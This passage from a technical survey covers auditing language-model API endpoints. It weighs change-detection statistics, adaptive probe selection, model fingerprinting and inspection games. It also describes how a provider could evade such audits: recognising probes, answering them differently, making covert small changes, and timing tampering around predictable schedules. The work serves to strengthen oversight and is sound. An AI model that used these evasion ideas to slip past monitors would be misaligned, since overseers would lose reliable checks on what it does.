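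The results are purely theoretical, and calibration requires many samples. With five candidate models and twenty probes that each have two possible replies, the procedure needs about 415,000 replies to be 95% confident of catching every difference of 30 percentage points or more and accepting none below 20 points. An auditor could generate that many from local copies of the models, but not from a rate-limited endpoint.

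A second language model can also write probes during the test. In *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026), this model writes questions that suit the service's subject, then asks follow-up questions based on the service's answers. The aim is again to identify the model behind the service. With three initial questions, the method picked the right model from 27 candidates in 80.6% of cases, compared with 48.1% for the best competing method with fixed questions. With one initial question, it picked the right model in 56% to 66% of cases.

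This method adapts the wording of the probes rather than the share of queries each one gets, so a new question has no baseline for detecting change. Li and colleagues solve this by putting the same follow-up to all the candidates, and they assume that the model behind the service stays the same during the test. An auditor with a trusted copy of the model could put each new question to both the copy and the endpoint. Without a copy, the auditor would first have to collect baseline replies from the endpoint, and the model might already have changed.

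When a relay service replaces a model completely, choosing probes carefully may save too few queries to be worth the effort. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, send five fixed multiple-choice prompts 50 times each. They expect some prompts to separate two given models better than others, so they combine the results in a way that lets the strongest evidence dominate. Their test still sends the weak prompts as often as the strong ones, but it needs few queries anyway. With only ten replies per prompt, or 50 in total, it gave the right verdict about 98% of the time for a DeepSeek model, 92% for a GLM model, and nearly always for Claude and GPT models.

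### From pool to alarm

These methods can be combined into a full procedure, most of which has yet to be tested on deployed language models.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| 1. List the changes that matter and build a cheap set of probes that would reveal them | Untested: theory by Das and Gupta for a related task |
| 2. Add border inputs to catch changes that nobody has foreseen | Tested on live endpoints |
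| 3. Collect about 50 baseline replies for each probe | Tested on live endpoints, for border inputs |
| 4. Group the probes whose replies are likely to shift together | Untested for raising alarms: Chen and colleagues tested groups for measuring shifts |
| 5. Choose each probe with the greedy rule, staying with it while its sum is positive | Tested in simulations with artificial data |
| 6. Compare replies with a null wide enough to allow for baseline error, and raise the alarm at $\log\gamma$ | Untested on language models: the guarantee has a proof |
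| 7. After an alarm, send probes that measure the affected behaviour | Tested separately, on commercial classifiers |
| 8. Replace border inputs whose ties have broken, and collect new baselines | Untested as a repeated cycle |

Bortolato's upper-confidence rule could replace the greedy rule in step 5. Its advantage is that it has been tested on real replies from language models, although the test did not include a changepoint.

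For a pool of twenty probes, step 3 takes 1,000 queries, or 67 days at fifteen a day. Suppose that one probe then moves from 50% to 90% and the auditor allows for three standard errors in each baseline. The greedy rule needs at most about 170 queries, or 11 days, by the same formula that gave 93 with exact baselines. Rotation with one sum per probe would need about 1,720, or nearly four months. The calculated saving is still large, but it depends on the auditor having guessed the size of the shift and on replies being independent.

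No published study appears to have run a bandit change detector on live language-model endpoints. Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT and log-probability tracking on live endpoints, but in each test they sent the same prompts on a fixed schedule. Chen and colleagues sampled adaptively from real services, but they compared the services on two known dates. They presumably replayed stored predictions, since they averaged most results over 1,500 runs.

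An experimenter could run a first test without a provider's cooperation by hosting an open-weight model and altering it at random times, in ways that affect one probe, several or all. The experimenter would then compare the greedy rule with rotation at the same measured false-alarm rate.

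## When a provider can recognise or predict the probes

The delay formulas for these policies assume that a changed model's replies to a probe don't depend on the auditor's policy. For example, if a change raises the share of As on one probe to 90%, the share is 90% however often the auditor sends that probe. This assumption holds for a compiler bug, but it may not hold when a provider wants to pass the audit, because the provider can choose what to change based on what it expects the auditor to send.

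This matters even with a single probe. Lorden's first-order formula for the delay, $\log\gamma$ divided by the information per query, treats the new distribution as fixed. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) considers an adversary who knows $\gamma$ and makes a smaller change when $\gamma$ is larger. The delay can then grow in proportion to $\gamma$ instead of its logarithm. In the running example, a shift from 50% to 51% provides 0.0002 nats per query, so the formula gives a delay of 46,000 queries. A false alarm may come long before that, after 10,000 queries, so an alarm would be almost no evidence that the model had changed.

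A small change also does less damage per query, so Ramtin and colleagues measure the total damage before detection as well. If the damage per query is proportional to the shift, halving the shift halves it but quadruples the delay, so the total damage doubles. The total keeps growing as the shift shrinks until the delay approaches the mean time to false alarm.

### Recognition and prediction

A provider recognises a probe if it can tell, when the request arrives, that the sender is an auditor. It predicts the probes if it knows beforehand which behaviours the auditor will test, even if it can't identify any single request as a probe. The auditor needs probes that look like ordinary requests to prevent recognition, and needs to choose what to test partly at random to prevent prediction.

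Neither defence helps with behaviour outside the pool, because no policy can detect a change that affects only inputs the auditor never sends.

Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, prove that the more a probe's sensitivity to tampering exceeds that of ordinary inputs, the easier the probe is to distinguish from them. An auditor who fears recognition may therefore have to use less sensitive probes. The sensitivity of border inputs also depends on the provider applying the low temperature the auditor requested. *API-TAIL* avoids this dependence by not assuming that the endpoint applies any requested sampling settings.

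### Testing with ordinary requests

Zhu and colleagues designed their rank-based uniformity test for providers that might treat suspicious queries differently. The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. An audit has five steps:

1. Send 100 prompts to the API, each of them once.
2. Have a local copy of the authentic model answer each prompt 100 times.
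3. Score every reply. The copy ranks all possible tokens by probability at each position, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the reply.
4. For each prompt, find the fraction of the copy's replies that score below the API's reply, breaking ties at random.
5. Test whether the 100 fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the API runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to land anywhere among the copy's replies, so the fractions should be even. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they are from that. With the $n$ fractions sorted as $r_{(1)}\le\dots\le r_{(n)}$, it is

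$$\omega^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(r_{(i)}-\frac{i-\tfrac12}{n}\Big)^2+\frac{1}{12n},$$

which is smallest when the fractions are equally spaced.

The fractions should be even whatever the prompts are. The auditor can therefore use new prompts for every audit, so the provider has no fixed pool to learn. The 100 API calls take about a week at fifteen a day.

Zhu and colleagues measured the test's power by sending a share of the requests to a substitute model and recording how often the test rejected equality at the 5% level. They averaged this rate over all shares from 0 to 100%. A useless test scores about 0.05.

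| What the substitute is | Average power |
|---|---|
| The same model at 8 bits per weight | 0.05 for Gemma and Mistral, 0.13 for Llama |
| The same model at 4 bits per weight | 0.39 to 0.64 |
| The same model with a hidden jailbreaking prompt | 0.86 to 0.90 |

A test that detected every substitution affecting more than 36% of requests, and none affecting fewer, would score 0.64. The test also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data, and it outperformed two other tests when the substitute was a completely different model. But all three tests almost always failed to detect 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. Power also varied with the subject of the prompts. For 4-bit Gemma, average power fell from 0.39 on conversations to 0.14 on programming tasks.

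The test by Zhu and colleagues was less affected by formatting than the text-comparison test by Gao and colleagues. On one live Mistral endpoint, Gao and colleagues' test rejected equality in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each reply. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%, close to the 19% for their own test. Both tests rejected equality in at least 94% of trials for Llama endpoints at two providers.

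Ordinary prompts are harder to recognise as probes, but Zhu and colleagues did not test their method against a provider that knows how it works. Their method also needs open weights. For closed models sold through a relay, *KBF* uses the official API as the reference and sends questions near the edge of what the reference model knows. These questions are harmless, and the auditor can keep generating new ones. In a study of 16 endpoints, the method detected all 155 economically relevant substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. An auditor who suspects the official provider can't use it this way, because the reference might have changed too.

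### When the answers may not be genuine

A provider that recognises a probe may give a different answer from the one users would get. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, studied whether an auditor can detect this. They trained 1,500 small classifiers, then trained neural networks to judge whether a reported answer to a query was the classifier's real one.

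When the auditor saw only the predicted label, the AUC stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the auditor's network. A label alone doesn't show which input produced it. Access to the classifier's raw score raised the AUC by an average of 0.08. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. More queries helped only when the auditor had access to the score or hidden layers, and queries beyond about 100 per classifier added little.

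These classifiers took five numbers as input and gave a yes-or-no answer, so the figures may not carry over to language models, whose replies contain much more information. The auditor also had no trusted copy to check the answers against. Still, the study is a reason not to respond to suspected manipulation by sending more of the same queries. Goyal and colleagues mention choosing queries adaptively as a resource their framework could cover, but they did not test it.

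Another defence is to make the provider prove how it produced an answer. In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, which fixes the model without revealing it. The auditor sends random requests that look like any other user's and asks for a proof only after receiving the reply. The proof shows how far the computation deviated from the committed model, because rounding makes an exact match impossible.

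The number of audits depends on the share of requests that the provider handles dishonestly, and not on how many users it has. If that share is $\alpha$, each dishonest reply is caught with probability $d$, and honest replies never raise an alarm, then missing the fraud with probability at most $\eta$ takes

$$N=\frac{\log\eta}{\log(1-\alpha d)}$$

audits. With $\alpha$ at 10%, $d$ at only 1% and $\eta$ at 5%, this is about 3,000, or 200 days at fifteen a day. If the provider cheats on 1% of requests, the number rises tenfold to about 30,000. In the CUSUM example, the same dilution would multiply the delay by roughly a hundred.

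The scheme added about 1% to serving overhead in a prototype, but the provider has to install it. Guo and colleagues also assume that the provider can't tell an audit from a user's request, and that it cheats on at least 10% of requests because cheating on fewer would hardly be profitable. The proof therefore makes dishonest replies easier to detect, but auditors still need queries that look like users' requests.

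### An inspection game on twenty probes

Now suppose that the provider can't recognise individual requests but knows the pool and the auditor's policy. It changes one of twenty behaviours, moving the matching probe from 50% to 90%, and picks the one that the auditor will take longest to detect. If the auditor sends probe $a$ in a fixed share $p_a$ of queries, the delay for a change on that probe is about

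$$\frac{b}{p_a D_a},$$

where $b$ is the threshold. The auditor wants the largest of the twenty delays to be as small as possible.

If the probes are equally informative, uniform sampling is best, because any other division leaves some probe with less than a twentieth of the queries. At the cautious threshold of 12.2, the delay is about 660 queries, or 44 days, whichever behaviour the provider changes.

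An auditor might instead explore on 20% of queries, as in epsilon-greedy detection, and use the rest to repeat other probes, perhaps those that revealed the last change. The changed probe then receives one query in a hundred, and the detection delay rises to about 3,300 queries, or more than seven months.

When probes differ in sensitivity, the auditor in this game equalises the delays by giving each probe a share of the queries proportional to $1/D_a$. This reverses the usual advice, because the least informative probes get the most queries. Suppose a change would move ten of the probes to 90% but the other ten only to 70%. Uniform sampling takes up to about 2,970 queries. Giving each of the weaker probes 8.2% of the queries and each of the stronger ones 1.8% reduces the worst case to about 1,810. An oracle, which knows where the change will come, would never divide its queries this way.

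The auditor can also account for harm. If tampering with one behaviour would do five times as much harm per query as tampering with any other, the auditor should divide the queries so that the harm done before detection is the same whichever behaviour is tampered with. With equally sensitive probes, the dangerous behaviour then gets 21% of the queries and has a detection delay of about 160, compared with about 800 for each of the others.

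### What a floor on exploration guarantees

The game so far doesn't let the auditor follow up suspicious replies, which is the main advantage of an adaptive policy. The greedy rule needs at most about 100 queries to detect a change that stays the same, at a threshold of 12.2, even if the provider knows the rule and picks the probe. But the rule goes through the pool in a fixed order, so a provider might work out which behaviour is due for testing. If the provider then adjusts its replies accordingly, the bound no longer holds.

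Exploration gives a weaker guarantee that holds even when the provider can predict probes. Before each query, the auditor privately chooses at random between exploring, with probability $\epsilon$, and following any other policy. To explore, the auditor sends one of the $K$ probes at random. The auditor keeps a separate CUSUM for each probe, using only the replies to exploratory queries.

Suppose probe $a$ has changed. Let $Z_t$ be the log-likelihood ratio of the reply if query $t$ is exploratory and sends probe $a$, and zero otherwise. The coin doesn't depend on the past, so

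$$\mathbb{E}[Z_t\mid\text{past}]=\frac{\epsilon}{K}\,D_a.$$

The CUSUM for probe $a$ is never below the sum of the $Z_t$ since the changepoint, so the alarm comes no later than the query at which that sum reaches $b$. At that query the sum is at most $b+\ell_{\max}$, where $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest score a single reply can have. By Wald's identity, the average sum at that query equals the average number of queries times the average gain per query, which gives

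$$\mathbb{E}[\text{delay}]\le\frac{K\,(b+\ell_{\max})}{\epsilon\,D_a}.$$

With twenty probes and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the bound is about 3,500 queries, slightly above the earlier 3,300 because it allows for the last reply overshooting the threshold. The bound holds whatever the auditor does with the other 80% of the queries. The false-alarm guarantee also still holds, because the auditor chooses every probe before seeing the reply.

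The proof holds only if the provider treats the probe like a user's request and the change remains in force. If the change affects a random 16% of requests, the information per query falls by a factor of 45 and the guaranteed bound on the delay grows to about 150,000 queries. A floor on exploration therefore protects against a provider that predicts the probes, but it gives no protection against one that recognises them and little when the change affects only a small share of requests.

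A worst-case design doesn't necessarily include such a floor. *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2026) lets the new distribution under each experiment be any member of a known family and designs the test for the one that is hardest to detect. It also constrains the average share of time spent on each experiment before the change. The design covers changes of unknown size, but a security floor has to hold at every query, including those after the change.

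### Predictable and random schedules

Inspectors of nuclear plants had to decide when to check long before auditors of language models did. In *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game*, Krieger (2008) considers a plant that inspectors check at the end of each year and once in between. The operator chooses when to begin an illegal action and wants it to go unnoticed for as long as possible. If the operator knows the date of the interim visit, the inspector's best choice is the middle of the year, and the action can go undetected for half a year. No fixed pair of visit and start dates is stable, because one side could always do better by changing its date. When the inspector draws the visit date at random from the best distribution, the expected time to detection falls to about 37% of the year, or 135 days instead of 183.

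Field evidence also favours unpredictable inspections. Chile bans sales of hake, an endangered fish, every September. In *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak (2018) ran a randomised trial of market inspections and used undercover shoppers to check whether vendors were still selling hake. Visits on a predictable schedule were not effective, while unpredictable and less frequent visits led to large reductions in illegal sales. More frequent visits backfired because vendors learned the inspectors' routines sooner. A later version of the study, *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022), finds that the timing of the vendors' countermeasures fits a model of learning.

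The shoppers in this trial were like ordinary prompts in an audit, because vendors had no reason to treat them differently from other customers. The result on frequency is also relevant to the formulas above, in which more queries always shorten the delay, because those formulas assume that the provider learns nothing from the queries. An auditor who sends more queries should probably also renew the pool more often.

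Even unannounced inspections can be predictable. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi find in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* that US nursing homes reduce their effort just after an inspection, when another is unlikely, and increase it as the next one approaches. Patient survival follows the same pattern. A model provider could respond in the same way if an auditor probes one behaviour heavily for a week and then leaves it alone for months. A floor on the probability of probing each behaviour at every query rules out such safe periods.

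The auditor doesn't have to keep the selection rule secret. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), an inspector has fewer inspections than time periods, and the other side can count the inspections. When both sides choose simultaneously, both act at random. If the inspector instead commits publicly to the same random schedule, the other side obeys the rules while inspections remain, and the inspector does better. An auditor could likewise publish the value of $\epsilon$ and the kinds of behaviour in the pool, but keep the individual draws private. The model also gives a reason not to use up a limited number of probes early, since nothing deters violations once the inspections run out.

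This deterrence is weaker for language models. Von Stengel assumes that an inspection always catches a violation in progress, but an auditor needs dozens of replies to the right probe to catch one. The auditor may also be able to punish the provider only through publicity.

Predictable rotation has the advantage of sending each probe exactly once in every twenty queries, while independent random draws leave a given probe out of sixty successive queries about 5% of the time. Shuffling the pool before each round still sends every probe once per round but makes the order hard to predict. The auditor can also randomise the time of day, as long as each probe covers busy and quiet hours evenly enough to avoid false alarms from server load.

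### Whether exploitation is worth its cost

An auditor can combine the greedy rule with random exploration by tossing the coin before each query. In the table, a fixed change is one that doesn't respond to the auditor. The last column gives the first-order delay if the provider makes the greedy queries useless.

| Share of random queries | Fixed change, delay at most about | Delay if only random queries help |
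|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 queries | no limit |
| 20% | 130 queries | 3,300 queries |
| 50% | 200 queries | 1,330 queries |
| 100% | 660 queries | 660 queries |

The right share depends on how likely the auditor thinks it is that the provider will react. Let $r$ be that probability. Using the bounds as estimates, the average delay is about

$$(1-r)\,\frac{100}{1-\epsilon}+r\,\frac{660}{\epsilon}.$$

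If $r$ is 1%, this is smallest when about 20% of the queries are chosen at random, and the best share rises to 46% if $r$ is 10%. The usual settings for epsilon-greedy detection therefore suit an auditor who is nearly certain that the provider won't react.

The argument against exploitation is that it helps least against deliberate tampering, where the stakes are highest. A provider that tampers with a model has a reason to avoid the behaviours that the auditor tests most, and repeated queries give it more chances to learn which ones those are. Uniform sampling leaves no neglected behaviour for it to target. But heavy testing can deter tampering with the behaviours that matter most, even if it never produces an alarm. An auditor that gave up exploitation altogether would also take several times longer to notice ordinary faults.

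Ordinary drift doesn't raise this problem because it doesn't depend on which probes an auditor sends. The theory's assumption therefore held for the compiler bug in Claude's servers and Together AI's replacement of a Mistral model, and an adaptive auditor could safely have chosen probes based on earlier results. For changes like these, sending half of the queries at random would delay the alarm in the twenty-probe example by about a week at fifteen queries a day. That is a modest delay to accept when auditing a relay that profits from serving a cheaper model, but an auditor who mainly expects accidents could reasonably keep the random share closer to 20%.
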